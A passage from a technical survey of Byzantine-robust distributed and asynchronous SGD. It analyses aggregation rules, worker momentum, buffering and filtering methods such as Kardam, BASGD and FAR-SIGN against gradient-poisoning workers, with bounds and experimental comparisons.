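The *Fall of Empires* attack, by Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, also uses small values, but in the opposite direction to the honest mean. It is most dangerous late in training, when the true gradient has shrunk but the noise has not. Subtracting 0.9 from each honest value in the example to represent this stage gives -0.2, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which average 0.12. If the two Byzantine workers send -0.1, the median and the trimmed mean are both 0, so the model stops moving. Krum returns -0.1, which moves the model in the direction that increases the loss.

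Each such error is small, but the errors accumulate while the random noise partly cancels. Over 10,000 rounds, noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ per round adds up to about $100\sigma$, whereas a constant bias of $0.1\sigma$ per round adds up to $1{,}000\sigma$.

### Why the server has to remember who sent what

Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this weakness affects every rule without memory. Their theorem covers any algorithm whose result would be the same if someone shuffled the workers' names in each round. For a strongly convex loss with curvature at least $\mu$ and gradient noise of variance $\sigma^2$, an attacker can keep the loss above its minimum by an amount proportional to

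$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

however long training runs.

A simple case shows why. Suppose there are 100 honest workers, and each computes its gradient on one random example. A common example has its minimum at 0 and gives the gradient $x$. One example in ten is rare, has its minimum at 10 and gives $x-10$. The best model is therefore 1. Now suppose instead that all the real examples are common, so the best model is 0, but ten Byzantine workers always send $x-10$. In both cases the server receives about ninety values of $x$ and ten of $x-10$ in every round. A rule that looks only at these values has to treat the two cases alike, so it gets at least one of them wrong. (In the first case the number of rare examples varies from round to round. An attacker with a few more workers can imitate that too.)

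The two cases differ only over time. When every worker is honest, the rare gradients come from different workers each round, but under attack they keep coming from the same ten. A server that tracks each worker could tell the cases apart after a few rounds.

Krum, Bulyan and the two medians keep no record of which workers contributed to earlier outputs. Centred clipping stores its last output, but not who contributed to it, so the theorem applies to it as well. The theorem also applies to momentum on the server, which averages past outputs without tracking the senders.

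The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose is momentum on the workers. Each honest worker sends a running average of its own gradients,

$$m_i \leftarrow (1-\beta)\,g_i+\beta\,m_i,$$

and the server applies a robust rule to these averages. In the example, honest workers that sometimes draw rare examples all end up sending about $x-1$, while ten Byzantine workers that keep sending $x-10$ stand out from ninety that send $x$.

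With $\beta=0.9$, averaging cuts the variance of the noise to about a nineteenth, and its standard deviation by a factor of 4.4, if the model moves slowly. An attacker that shifts its vectors by one of the original standard deviations is then 4.4 of the new ones from the mean. It can use a smaller shift to stay hidden, but that does less damage.

For any rule that meets the strict definition above, worker momentum brings the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds down to roughly

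$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\left(\frac{1}{n}+\delta\right)}$$

when workers share the same data. This goes to zero, so the attacker can slow training but not leave a permanent error. With five Byzantine workers out of 25, the bracket is 0.24 instead of 0.04, so the guarantee needs about six times as many rounds as without them.

Variance reduction speeds this up. In one form, each worker computes two gradients on the same sample, one at the current model and one at the previous model, and uses the difference to correct its running average for the model's movement:

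$$m_i \leftarrow g_i(x_t)+\beta\left(m_i-g_i(x_{t-1})\right).$$

The average squared gradient then falls in proportion to $T^{-2/3}$ instead of $T^{-1/2}$. Making it 100 times smaller takes about 1,000 times as many rounds, compared with 10,000 times for ordinary worker momentum. However, each round requires twice the computation.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested worker momentum on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine (11 for the *Fall of Empires* attack). Momentum generally improved all five robust rules they tried, especially against the two attacks that hide in noise. Centred clipping did best in almost every test, and its accuracy came close to that of training without an attack. Its accuracy was also stable across clipping radii from 0.1 to 1,000, so the radius does not seem to need careful tuning. The proven guarantee is much weaker than these results. It covers Byzantine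 shares only up to 10%, and at that share, with $c=4000$, it allows a squared error of $400\rho^2$.

Worker momentum also requires the set of Byzantine workers to stay the same from round to round. If the set could change each round, the lower limit would apply to every algorithm, with or without memory. An attacker that can rejoin under new names gets much the same advantage. Phones that take part in training only once have no history to average, so the method suits a fixed group of machines better than a large, changing population. BASGDm applies worker momentum to asynchronous training.

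### The error floor when workers hold different data

Momentum averages out noise, but a worker with unusual data differs from the others in the same direction every round. Its running average of gradients therefore stays different, as a Byzantine worker's does, and some error remains however long training runs.

Recent work measures this error floor with a second definition of robustness, which doesn't require honest inputs to come from the same distribution. A rule $F$ has robustness coefficient $\kappa$ if, for every possible group $S$ of $n-f$ inputs,

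$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n)-\bar{x}_S\|^2\le \kappa\,\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in S}\|x_i-\bar{x}_S\|^2,$$

where $\bar{x}_S$ is the mean of that group. Any group of $n-f$ inputs could be the honest one, so the rule has to stay near the mean of each. No rule can have a coefficient below $f/(n-2f)$.

The other ingredient is a limit on how much honest workers disagree. If $f_i$ is worker $i$'s loss and $f_H$ is the average loss over the honest workers, the usual assumption is that

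$$\frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\ \text{honest}}\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_H(x)\|^2\le G^2+B^2\|\nabla f_H(x)\|^2.$$

The constant $G$ measures disagreement that remains at the best model, and $B$ measures disagreement that grows with the gradient.

Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, give error floors for the squared gradient under these assumptions. Up to constants, they are

$$\frac{\kappa(\sigma^2+G^2)}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{without worker momentum}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\kappa G^2}{1-\kappa B^2}\ \text{with it,}$$

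provided that $\kappa B^2$ is small enough. With $\kappa=0.3$, $\sigma^2=10$, $G^2=1$ and $B=0$, momentum lowers the floor from 3.3 to 0.3. They also prove matching lower limits, so a better proof could not remove either floor for this class of rules. The proof of these limits uses an artificial rule that makes the largest error its coefficient allows in every round. A particular rule on a particular task may do better.

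In tests on handwritten digits with 17 workers and no attack, momentum made little difference when workers held very different data and used batches of 64. When workers had similar data but computed each gradient on one example, momentum brought the robust rules close to plain averaging. With four Byzantine workers, very different data and noisy gradients, momentum always helped, but a gap remained.

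A limit that holds for every distributed algorithm also shows how quickly heterogeneity reduces the number of faults a system can survive. As Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, restate it, no algorithm can guarantee a squared gradient below

$$\frac{G^2}{4}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f},$$

and no useful guarantee exists once the Byzantine share exceeds $1/(2+B^2)$. With $B^2=1$ the limit is a third of the workers instead of half. For 25 workers and $G^2=1$, five Byzantine workers put the floor at 0.125 and eight put it at 2.

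Assuming too many Byzantine workers can also make the aggregate less accurate. According to Ruan and colleagues, even if every worker is honest, a rule designed for $f$ faults can have a squared error of at least $f/(n-f)$ times the spread of the inputs. With 25 workers, this factor is 0.25 for a rule designed for five faults and about 0.04 for a rule designed for one.

### Averaging before applying the rule

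The server can lower the error by bringing honest inputs closer together before it applies the robust rule. Bucketing and nearest-neighbour mixing both do this, and the server can combine either with most existing rules.

In bucketing, the server shuffles the inputs, divides them into groups of $s$, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. This divides the variance of the honest inputs by about $s$ and also helps with uneven noise. In the example where gradients are +1 or -1, about half of all pairs average to 0, so with enough workers the median of the pair averages is almost certainly 0, which is correct.

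However, one Byzantine worker corrupts the average of its bucket. With 25 workers, five of them Byzantine, buckets of two give 13 averages, of which at most five are bad. Buckets of three give nine averages, and five bad ones would be a majority. The bucket size must therefore shrink as the Byzantine share grows. With no Byzantine workers, a single bucket would return the plain mean, as the strict definition requires.

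Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each input with the average of the $n-f$ inputs closest to it, including itself. In the example with two 10s, the five inputs nearest to each honest value are the five honest ones, so they all become 1.02. Each 10 becomes 4.7, because its average includes both 10s and three honest values. The median of the mixed values is then exactly the honest mean. Mixing does not reduce the number of inputs, so it keeps the full majority of honest workers, but the server has to compare every pair of vectors, as in Krum. Mixing also works less well when Byzantine vectors are close enough to honest ones to enter their averages.

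Both methods lower $\kappa$, but neither removes the error floor.

### How much better Multi-Krum is than Krum

Practitioners tend to prefer Multi-Krum to Krum because Krum discards all but one gradient. Until recently, this preference had little theoretical support. *AGGREGATHOR* (Damaskinos, El Mhamdi et al., 2019) proved that training with Multi-Krum still reaches a region where the gradient is small, but this guarantee does not bound how far the rule's output can be from the honest mean. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz et al., 2026) gives the first such bound. It defines a rule's coefficient as the smallest $\kappa$ for which the inequality above holds, and proves upper and lower bounds on this coefficient for both Krum and Multi-Krum.

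Their formulas and those that Gaucher and colleagues list give the following ranges for 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine. A smaller coefficient is better.

| Rule | Coefficient is at least | Coefficient is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Centred clipping, in the form Gaucher and colleagues analyse | 0.13 | 0.29 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.13 | 1.31 |
| Multi-Krum, averaging 90 vectors | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Geometric median | 0.13 | 5.06 |
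| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |

The ranges for Krum and Multi-Krum overlap, so these results support the practitioners' preference for Multi-Krum but don't prove that it has the smaller coefficient. In this case, Multi-Krum's upper limit falls below Krum's only when the server averages about 39 or more vectors.

The lower limit for Multi-Krum comes from a situation that could arise in practice. Suppose two of seven workers send -1, three send 0 and two send 0.99, and the server averages the five vectors with the lowest scores. The 0.99s get slightly lower scores than the -1s, so Multi-Krum keeps them and returns about 0.4. If the workers that sent 0.99 are the Byzantine ones, the honest mean is -0.4 and the error is 0.8. The trimmed mean returns 0, halving the error to 0.4. With Multi-Krum, the attackers both add their own values to the average and push two honest workers' values out of it.

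Bareilles and colleagues use each vector's $n-f-1$ nearest neighbours, one more than the original Krum. This changes Krum's output in the earlier example from 0.9 to 1.0. An engineer who relies on their limits should use the same number of neighbours.

Gaucher and colleagues' formula for centred clipping, $2f/(n-3f)$, gives the lowest upper limit in the table. It holds for Byzantine shares below a third, while the original proof covered only shares up to 10%. The limit is close to the minimum for any rule except when the Byzantine share nears a third, where it grows quickly. With 30 of 100 workers Byzantine, it is 6, compared with a minimum of 0.75.

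### What robust aggregation costs to run

Damaskinos and colleagues measured how much robust rules slow training in AggregaThor, the system they built on Google's TensorFlow software. They trained an image classifier with 1.75 million parameters on 19 workers, with no attack and the rules set to tolerate four faults. Ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes 9 seconds to reach half its final accuracy. Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan 43% longer. Plain averaging inside AggregaThor was 7% slower than ordinary TensorFlow, so the rules cause only part of the overhead.

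Aggregation took 27% of the running time with Multi-Krum, 35% with the median and 52% with Bulyan. These shares fall when workers spend longer computing each gradient, as with a larger model. The shares rise with the number of workers, because Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan compare every pair of gradients. The median matched the accuracy of ordinary averaging with batches of 250 but not with batches of 20, where the gradients were noisier.

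The coding method DRACO is faster than the geometric median, which is a slow aggregation rule, but it has no such advantage over faster rules. It processed at most a tenth as many batches per second as AggregaThor.

Damaskinos and colleagues suggest that Multi-Krum alone is enough against attackers with no more computing power than the server. They estimate that finding a harmful vector that Multi-Krum would accept takes about $10^{20}$ operations per step for 100 workers and a billion parameters. But the attack by Baruch and colleagues needs only means and standard deviations, which take little computation, and Bulyan did not stop it either. Worker momentum is a better choice against that attack than a rule that requires more computation.

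Memory may matter more than computing time for large models. A thousand gradients, each with a billion 32-bit parameters, take up 4 terabytes in total, and Krum needs them all at once. With a fixed anchor, centred clipping can process each gradient as it arrives, clip its difference from the anchor, add the result to a running sum and delete the gradient.

Any of these rules can fail for two practical reasons. First, a faulty worker may send infinite or not-a-number (NaN) values, which make distances and averages NaN too, so the server has to handle them explicitly, as AggregaThor does. Second, workers may be able to change the model without going through the aggregation rule. In TensorFlow, any machine in the cluster could run code on any other, so a single Byzantine worker could have overwritten the parameters directly. Damaskinos and colleagues had to modify the software to prevent this.

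## Testing or buffering gradients that arrive one at a time

A robust rule compares several gradients, but an asynchronous server receives them one at a time. The server can test each gradient against earlier ones, as Kardam does, or store gradients until it has enough to compare, as BASGD does.

### Kardam's test for sudden changes

On a smooth loss, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the gradient. A gradient that jumps while the model barely moves is therefore suspicious. Damaskinos and colleagues turn this into a test called the Lipschitz filter. For each worker $p$ they define an empirical Lipschitz coefficient,

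$$\hat K_p=\frac{\|g_p-g_p^{\text{prev}}\|}{\|x_p-x_p^{\text{prev}}\|},$$

where the numerator is the change between the worker's last two gradients and the denominator is the distance between the two model versions that produced them. When a new gradient arrives, the server calculates a similar ratio. It divides the difference between the new gradient and the last one it applied by the distance the model moved in the last update. The server accepts the gradient only if this ratio is no larger than the $(n-f)$-th smallest of the $n$ workers' coefficients.

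Suppose the loss is $x^2/2$ and five workers, one of them Byzantine, have coefficients of 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 20. The limit is the fourth smallest, 1.1. The server's last update applied a gradient of 8 and moved the model from 8 to 7.2, a distance of 0.8.

| Sender of the next gradient | Gradient | Change from 8 | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest worker using the current model | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.0 | Accepted |
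| Byzantine worker sending -10 times the true gradient | -72 | 80 | 100 | Rejected |
| Honest slow worker whose model was still at 10 | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | Rejected |
| Byzantine worker repeating the last gradient | 8 | 0 | 0 | Accepted |

The filter limits how suddenly gradients change, not where they point, so an attacker that changes its gradients gradually can pass.

Sampling noise also causes false alarms. Suppose two honest gradients differ by 0.5 through noise alone. If one update moves the model by 0.08, the server's ratio is about 6. A worker's own coefficient usually covers several updates, so the model moves further between its two gradients. If it moves 0.8, the same noise adds only about 0.6 to the coefficient. Honest gradients can therefore exceed a limit based on the workers' coefficients, especially when the learning rate is low.

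Even if every worker is honest, the limit excludes the $f$ workers with the highest coefficients, so the filter keeps a share $(n-f)/n$ of the updates. Byzantine workers can make it exclude more honest ones by keeping their own coefficients very small. In the example, if the fifth worker's coefficient were 0 instead of 20, the limit would fall to 1.0 and exclude the honest worker at 1.1. At worst, $f$ honest workers lose their places in this way. The share of honest updates that the filter keeps therefore lies between

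$$\frac{n-2f}{n-f}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{n-f}{n}.$$

With ten workers and $f=3$, these bounds are 57% and 70%. Damaskinos and colleagues ran this configuration without any Byzantine workers. Kardam dropped 27.9% of gradients with an inverse weight for old gradients and 19.6% with an exponential weight, so it kept 72% and 80%, both above the 70% upper bound. The proof counts workers rather than updates, which may explain the difference.

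### Kardam's limit on frequent senders

The Lipschitz filter does not stop flooding, and the impossibility theorem discussed earlier shows that Kardam cannot converge without some limit on successive gradients. A second test, the frequency filter, provides that limit. The server keeps a list of the workers that sent the last $2f$ accepted gradients and adds the sender of the new one. It rejects the new gradient if any $f$ workers together hold more than $f$ of the $2f+1$ places on the list.

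With $f=1$, any three consecutive accepted gradients must come from different workers. In the first section's example, gradients arrived from workers A, A, B, A, C and A. The filter accepts A's first gradient, rejects its second, accepts B's, rejects A's third, and accepts C's gradient and A's fourth. Worker A is honest, but the filter discards half its gradients because it is fast.

Under Damaskinos and colleagues' filter, any $2f+1$ consecutive accepted gradients must come from $2f+1$ different workers. This is stricter than their stated aim of limiting one worker to $f$ successive gradients. The filter forbids any $f$ workers from holding more than $f$ of these $2f+1$ places, and if one worker held two, that worker and $f-1$ others would hold at least $f+1$. At most $f$ of the $2f+1$ workers are Byzantine, so honest workers always supply a majority of the gradients.

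This protection can reject many gradients and slow training. With ten workers and $f=3$, a worker whose gradient has just been accepted must wait until six other workers have had gradients accepted. If gradients arrived from the ten workers in random order, the frequency filter alone would reject 60% of them. If the Lipschitz filter blocked every gradient from three Byzantine workers, the seven honest ones could contribute only by taking turns in a fixed order, at the pace of the slowest. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the frequency filter may be too harsh and can force workers into nearly a fixed rotation.

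### How many honest gradients Kardam rejects

Damaskinos and colleagues tested Kardam under attack only once, with three of ten workers sending their gradients multiplied by -10. Kardam removed all of the Byzantine gradients, but this result means little unless we also know what share of the honest gradients it removed.

Xie and colleagues used the same attack on CIFAR-10 to compare Kardam with their own method, Zeno++. Kardam again removed all the Byzantine gradients, but it also rejected nearly 99% of the honest ones. The resulting model was worse than one the server trained alone on a separate set of 2,500 images.

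The two methods were designed for different attackers:

| | Kardam | Zeno++ |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of workers | The server must know who sent each gradient | Workers can be anonymous |
| Successive gradients from one worker | The frequency filter limits them | No limit |
| Byzantine workers | Fewer than a third | Any number |
| Trusted data | Not needed | Needed |

The comparison therefore put Kardam at a disadvantage, since four or eight of the ten workers were Byzantine and Kardam's guarantee requires $n>3f+1$. Damaskinos and colleagues' own test, with ten workers and three faults, is one worker short of this condition. Xie and colleagues attribute the poor result partly to Kardam's assumption that honest workers supply at least $f+1$ of any $2f+1$ successive gradients. Kardam enforces this condition on the gradients it accepts, by rejecting the rest, rather than assuming it of the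 gradients it receives.

The frequency filter could produce a figure like 99% by itself. If the engineer sets it to tolerate four faults, any nine consecutive accepted gradients must come from nine different workers. Once the Lipschitz filter has blocked four Byzantine workers, only six remain, which is too few to meet this requirement, so training stops.

In *BASGD* (2020), Yang and Li tested Kardam on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers, three of them Byzantine, and counted the gradients that each filter dropped. Together the filters removed about half of the honest gradients and about half of the Byzantine ones, no better than rejecting gradients at random. If 27 workers send the true gradient and three send -10 times it, the average is $(27-30)/30=-0.1$ times the true gradient. Removing equal shares of both groups leaves that average unchanged, so the model still moves in the wrong direction.

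These results suggest that Kardam's behaviour depends heavily on the order in which gradients arrive, the noise and the choice of $f$. An engineer who tries it should log how often it rejects gradients from workers known to be honest, because a filter that rejects nearly everything also has a high detection rate.

Kardam's theory also has a limit that more training does not remove. Its guarantee that accepted gradients point roughly the right way holds only while the true gradient is longer than about $\sqrt d\,\sigma$, where $d\sigma^2$ is the total variance of a gradient's noise. Damaskinos and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient likewise contains a $d\sigma^2$ term that does not shrink.

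### BASGD: sorting arrivals into buffers

Buffered asynchronous SGD (BASGD) lets the server use an ordinary robust rule. The server keeps $B$ buffers and assigns each worker to one of them. When a gradient arrives, the server adds it to the running average in that worker's buffer and immediately sends the worker the latest model, so the worker is never idle. Once every buffer holds at least one gradient, the server applies the robust rule to the $B$ averages, updates the model and empties the buffers.

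Yang and Li illustrate the assignment with 15 workers and five buffers. Worker $s$ uses buffer $s \bmod 5$, so workers 1, 6 and 11 share buffer 1, and workers 5, 10 and 15 share buffer 0. Suppose the true gradient is about 1, and workers 4 and 6 are Byzantine and send $-19$.

| Arrival | Worker | Gradient | Buffer | Average in that buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 6 (Byzantine) | -19 | 1 | -19 |
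| 3 | 6 (Byzantine) | -19 | 1 | -19 |
| 4 | 11 | 1.0 | 1 | -12.3 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 12 | 0.9 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 7 | 4 (Byzantine) | -19 | 4 | -19 |
| 8 | 10 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The eighth gradient to arrive goes into the last empty buffer. The five buffer averages are 1.2, -12.3, 1.0, 0.8 and -19, and their median is 0.8. The plain mean of the eight gradients would have been -6.5. If worker 6 had sent a thousand gradients instead of two, they would all have gone into buffer 1 and the median would still be 0.8.

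Yang and Li suggest $B=2r+1$ buffers for the median, where $r$ is the number of Byzantine workers. Each worker can reach only one buffer, so the Byzantine workers can corrupt at most $r$ buffers, leaving at least $r+1$ clean. With fewer buffers, the clean ones might not be a majority, and more buffers would take longer to fill. If every buffer is equally likely to receive the next gradient, filling five takes 11.4 arrivals on average and filling 25 takes about 95. BASGD is ordinary asynchronous SGD when it has a single buffer and no robust rule, while with one buffer per worker the server waits for every worker.

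Corrupted buffers also waste gradients from honest workers. In the example, the two Byzantine workers share their buffers with four honest ones, whose gradients will have little effect on the median.

A buffer can stay empty if all its workers have crashed. The server therefore keeps a timer, and if too long passes without an update, it reassigns the workers that are still reporting so that every buffer has at least one. *Asynchronous Byzantine Federated Learning* (2024) contrasts this with bucketing, which shuffles the inputs in every round, and notes that BASGD remains sensitive to stragglers because the server has to wait for the buffers to fill. Reassignment cannot help if fewer than $B$ workers are reporting. If the $r$ Byzantine workers stay silent, the honest ones must fill all $2r+1$ buffers, so the system needs at least $3r+1$ workers, the same threshold as on an asynchronous network.

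### What BASGD guarantees

Yang and Li's main theorem assumes that most workers' delays stay below some limit. Here $r$ counts the workers that exceed the limit as well as the Byzantine ones. The robust rule must tolerate $q\ge r$ corrupted buffers, and the number of buffers must be of the same order as $r$. With a learning rate proportional to $1/\sqrt T$, the average squared gradient after $T$ updates is, up to constants, at most

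$$\frac{C_{\text{start}}+C_{\text{noise}}+C_{\text{delay}}}{\sqrt T}+\frac{r\,d\,D\,\sigma}{\sqrt{q-r+1}}+\frac{r\,d\,D\,\kappa}{\sqrt{q-r+1}}.$$

The first three terms shrink with more training. $C_{\text{start}}$ depends on how far the initial loss is above its minimum, and $C_{\text{noise}}$ depends on the size and noise of the buffered gradients. $C_{\text{delay}}$ grows in proportion to the delay limit.

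The last two terms never shrink. The first contains $D$, the greatest length of the true gradient, and $\sigma$, which measures sampling noise. It remains even when all workers share the same data, as one would expect from a rule that keeps no record of what each worker sent before. The second contains $\kappa$, the greatest difference between an honest worker's expected gradient and the overall one, so it appears only when workers' data differ. Using more buffers can lower both terms. With $r=2$, going from five buffers to eleven raises the number of corrupted buffers the median tolerates from two to five, which halves both terms but more than doubles the number of buffers to fill.

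This bound has little practical use for a large model, because the squared gradient can never exceed $D^2$ and the remaining terms, which are proportional to the number of parameters $d$, soon exceed that limit. A second theorem is more informative if the chosen rule already has a guarantee for synchronous training. In that case only one constant remains, the bias that the rule introduces. This bias is zero when there are no Byzantine workers, all workers share the same data and the server uses a single buffer. BASGD then converges at the usual rate for asynchronous SGD.

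Flooding can break the assumed limit on delay, but this affects BASGD less than methods that update on every arrival. A flooding worker can fill only its own buffer, so it cannot trigger an update until every other buffer has received a gradient.

### How BASGD performs in tests

Yang and Li trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 and a language model on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each with 30 workers. They compared BASGD with ordinary asynchronous SGD and Kardam. Without an attack, asynchronous SGD was the most accurate on CIFAR-10. BASGD was slightly less accurate, and its accuracy fell further as the number of buffers increased.

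The CIFAR-10 attack experiments used ten buffers against three Byzantine workers and 15 against six, slightly more than the minimum. When Byzantine workers added random noise to their gradients, asynchronous SGD and Kardam still converged but lost much of their accuracy. When Byzantine workers reversed and enlarged their gradients, both methods failed to converge, while BASGD continued to learn. BASGD also did best under attack on the language task. Both attacks are fairly crude, however, and neither keeps the malicious gradients within the normal variation among honest ones.

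The 2023 journal version, *Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning*, introduces BASGDm, which adds worker momentum. Momentum reduces noise, but in asynchronous training it also brings in older information. With a coefficient of 0.9, each worker averages roughly its last ten gradients, so a worker that reports once every 30 updates sends an average that goes back about 300 updates.

Otsuka and colleagues tested BASGDm on handwritten digits with 25 workers, five of them Byzantine. Under the *Fall of Empires* attack, BASGDm reached 96.0% accuracy, while their own method, THROTTLE, reached about 60%. They expect adding momentum to THROTTLE would narrow the gap. THROTTLE did better when Byzantine workers flooded the server with a fixed vector.

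Another experiment measured how buffering affects training when nobody attacks. With 40 workers on a least-squares problem, and plain averages in place of the robust rule, BASGD and BASGDm made less progress per gradient than synchronous training. Counting gradients ignores the time a synchronous server spends waiting, so this does not prove that BASGD is slower in practice, but BASGD must save a good deal of waiting time to be faster overall.

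### Estimating the missing gradients

*SecureAFL* combines a version of Kardam's first filter with a robust rule, but uses estimates instead of waiting for buffers to fill. Its filter takes the change from a worker's previous gradient to its new one and divides it by the distance between the two model versions. This avoids the mismatch between long and short movements in Kardam's test. The server accepts the gradient if this ratio is below the 80th percentile of all ratios so far.

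The server then estimates what each of the other workers would send for the current model $x_t$:

$$\hat g_k=g_k+H_k(x_t-x_k).$$

Here $g_k$ is worker $k$'s last gradient, $x_k$ is the model at which it was computed, and $H_k$ describes the curvature of the loss. The estimate uses the curvature correction from the first section. To avoid storing $H_k$, the server approximates its effect with L-BFGS, a standard method that uses a few recent changes in the model and gradients. The server then takes the coordinate-wise median of the estimates, together with the new gradient if it passed the filter.

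The *SecureAFL* experiments also provide a separate test of Kardam and BASGD. They used 50 workers with differing data, ten of them malicious, and delays of up to ten updates. The error rates on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 90%, were:

| Attack | Asynchronous SGD | Kardam | BASGD | SecureAFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 25% | 29% | 23% |
| Reversed gradients | 48% | 33% | 42% | 29% |
| Gaussian noise | 80% | 45% | 81% | 30% |
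| Min-Max, which keeps malicious updates close to honest ones | 84% | 82% | 88% | 32% |
| Adaptive attack | 86% | 87% | 89% | 35% |

Kardam did much better here than in Xie and colleagues' test. The server picked a worker at random for each update, so no worker could flood it with gradients, and only a fifth of the workers were malicious. But neither Kardam nor BASGD gave useful protection against the two subtler attacks. BASGD's results depend on how many buffers it had, since it would need at least 21 to outvote ten malicious workers.

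SecureAFL got good results, but each time a gradient arrives, the server has to estimate 49 vectors and take their median. It also has to store past models and gradients. The guarantee leaves an error that grows with the inaccuracy of the estimates, the noise and the differences between workers' data. As with Zeno++ and BASGD, the researchers who proposed the method also ran the comparison.

### FAR-SIGN: updating from one directional derivative at a time

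Paul, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Adversary-Robust Learning from Fully Asynchronous Directional Derivative Estimates*, limit what any one message can do to the model, so the server needs neither filters nor buffers. In their method, FAR-SIGN, the server sends a worker the model and a direction $a$. The worker returns a single number $Y$, the slope of the loss in that direction. The server keeps a running average $y$ of these numbers for each worker and direction, and on each arrival makes two changes:

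$$x_{n+1}=x_n-\alpha_n\,a\,\operatorname{sign}(y),\qquad y\leftarrow y+\beta_n(Y-y).$$

Only the sign of $y$ affects the model, so a Byzantine worker that sends a value of a billion moves it no further than one that sends 1.

The running average is necessary because a single noisy slope can have the wrong sign. Suppose the slope is -1 on nine examples out of ten and 19 on the tenth. The average slope is 1, but a single example gives the wrong sign 90% of the time. Earlier sign-based methods often assumed symmetric noise to rule this out. FAR-SIGN instead makes $\alpha_n$ shrink faster than $\beta_n$, so the model eventually moves slowly enough for the averages to keep up.

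The directions must also give honest workers more influence than Byzantine ones, whichever way the gradient points. If every worker covers all the parameters, this holds as long as fewer than half are Byzantine, but the server must store $d$ averages per worker. Each worker can instead use a single direction, so that the server stores only one number per worker. For a model with two parameters, four workers with directions (2, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (-2, 1) can tolerate one Byzantine worker.

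Paul and colleagues prove that the gradient converges to zero with probability 1, so there is no error floor. This doesn't conflict with the lower limit for rules without memory, because FAR-SIGN keeps a separate history for each worker. Delays need no fixed limit, though very long ones must be rare. After $n$ updates, the average gradient norm shrinks almost as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, close to the best possible rate. If workers can evaluate only the loss, they can estimate the gradient from its values at two nearby points, but the rate falls to about $n^{-1/6}$. These rates omit a large constant factor, which is proportional to the number of workers and to $m^{3/2}$, where $m$ is the number of directions per worker.

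The experiments used the gradient-free version of FAR-SIGN to train a network with 79,510 parameters on handwritten digits. Of the 51 workers, 12 were Byzantine. Each message covered 64 randomly chosen parameters. The baselines combined another gradient-free method with 25 buffers, as in BASGD, and one of six robust rules. The table compares FAR-SIGN with the best baseline for each measure.

| Attack | Time to 80% accuracy, FAR-SIGN | Time to 80%, fastest baseline | Highest accuracy, FAR-SIGN | Highest accuracy, best baseline |
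|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 s | 223 s | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| *A Little Is Enough* | 19 s | 266 s | 86.2% | 86.6% |
| Gaussian noise | 15 s | 205 s | 88.6% | 87.5% |
| Constant vector | 24 s | 249 s | 89.0% | 87.2% |
| Reversed sign | 37 s | 233 s | 86.9% | 86.0% |

FAR-SIGN was much faster than the baselines, mainly because its server changed 64 parameters at once, while the baselines had to rebuild vectors of 79,510 numbers, fill the buffers and run a robust rule. The baselines needed about as many evaluations of the loss as FAR-SIGN to reach a given accuracy. Better handling of slow workers played no part in the speedup, because Paul and colleagues imposed no delays and every worker used the current model. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about training with gradients or with real delays.

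FAR-SIGN doesn't need buffers, trusted data or symmetric noise, but it assumes that all honest workers have the same objective and that every worker is equally likely to send the next message. Flooding breaks the second assumption, and each extra message moves the model by another step. Paul and colleagues suggest dividing each worker's step by its probability of being next, which would cancel the advantage of sending more often. But the server would have to estimate those probabilities, and an attacker can change its sending rate at any time.

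## Deciding how much weight fast workers receive

A fast honest worker computes more gradients than a slow one, and a server that ignores the extra gradients loses much of the benefit of asynchronous training. But if the server uses them, a fast Byzantine worker also gains influence. Dahan and Levy weight each worker by the number of updates it has sent, so fast workers count for more. Otsuka and colleagues, in THROTTLE, instead shrink repeated updates from the same worker, which limits how much influence that worker can gain by being fast.

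### Weighting each worker by its number of updates

In Dahan and Levy's method, the server stores the latest vector from every worker and a count $s_i$ of the updates that worker $i$ has sent. When a vector arrives, the server replaces the sender's old vector, adds 1 to the sender's count and applies a robust rule to all $n$ stored vectors. The server can therefore compare each arrival with other vectors without making any worker wait.

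The rule uses the counts as weights. Suppose honest workers hold at least a share $1-\lambda$ of the total weight. Let $\bar x$ be the weighted mean of their vectors, and let $\rho^2$ be a weighted average of limits on their expected squared distances from $\bar x$. A rule with output $\hat x$ is $(c_\lambda,\lambda)$-weighted robust if

$$E\|\hat x-\bar x\|^2\le c_\lambda\,\rho^2.$$

When all workers have equal weight, $\lambda$ is the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. Ideally, $c_\lambda$ is proportional to $\lambda$, so that the error disappears when no worker is Byzantine.

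Both medians have weighted versions. To find the weighted median of several numbers, the server sorts them, adds up their weights from the lowest number upwards, and returns the number at which the total passes half. The coordinate-wise version does this for each parameter. The weighted geometric median is the point with the smallest weighted sum of distances to the vectors. Dahan and Levy prove that both have

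$$c_\lambda=\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{1-2\lambda}\right)^2,$$

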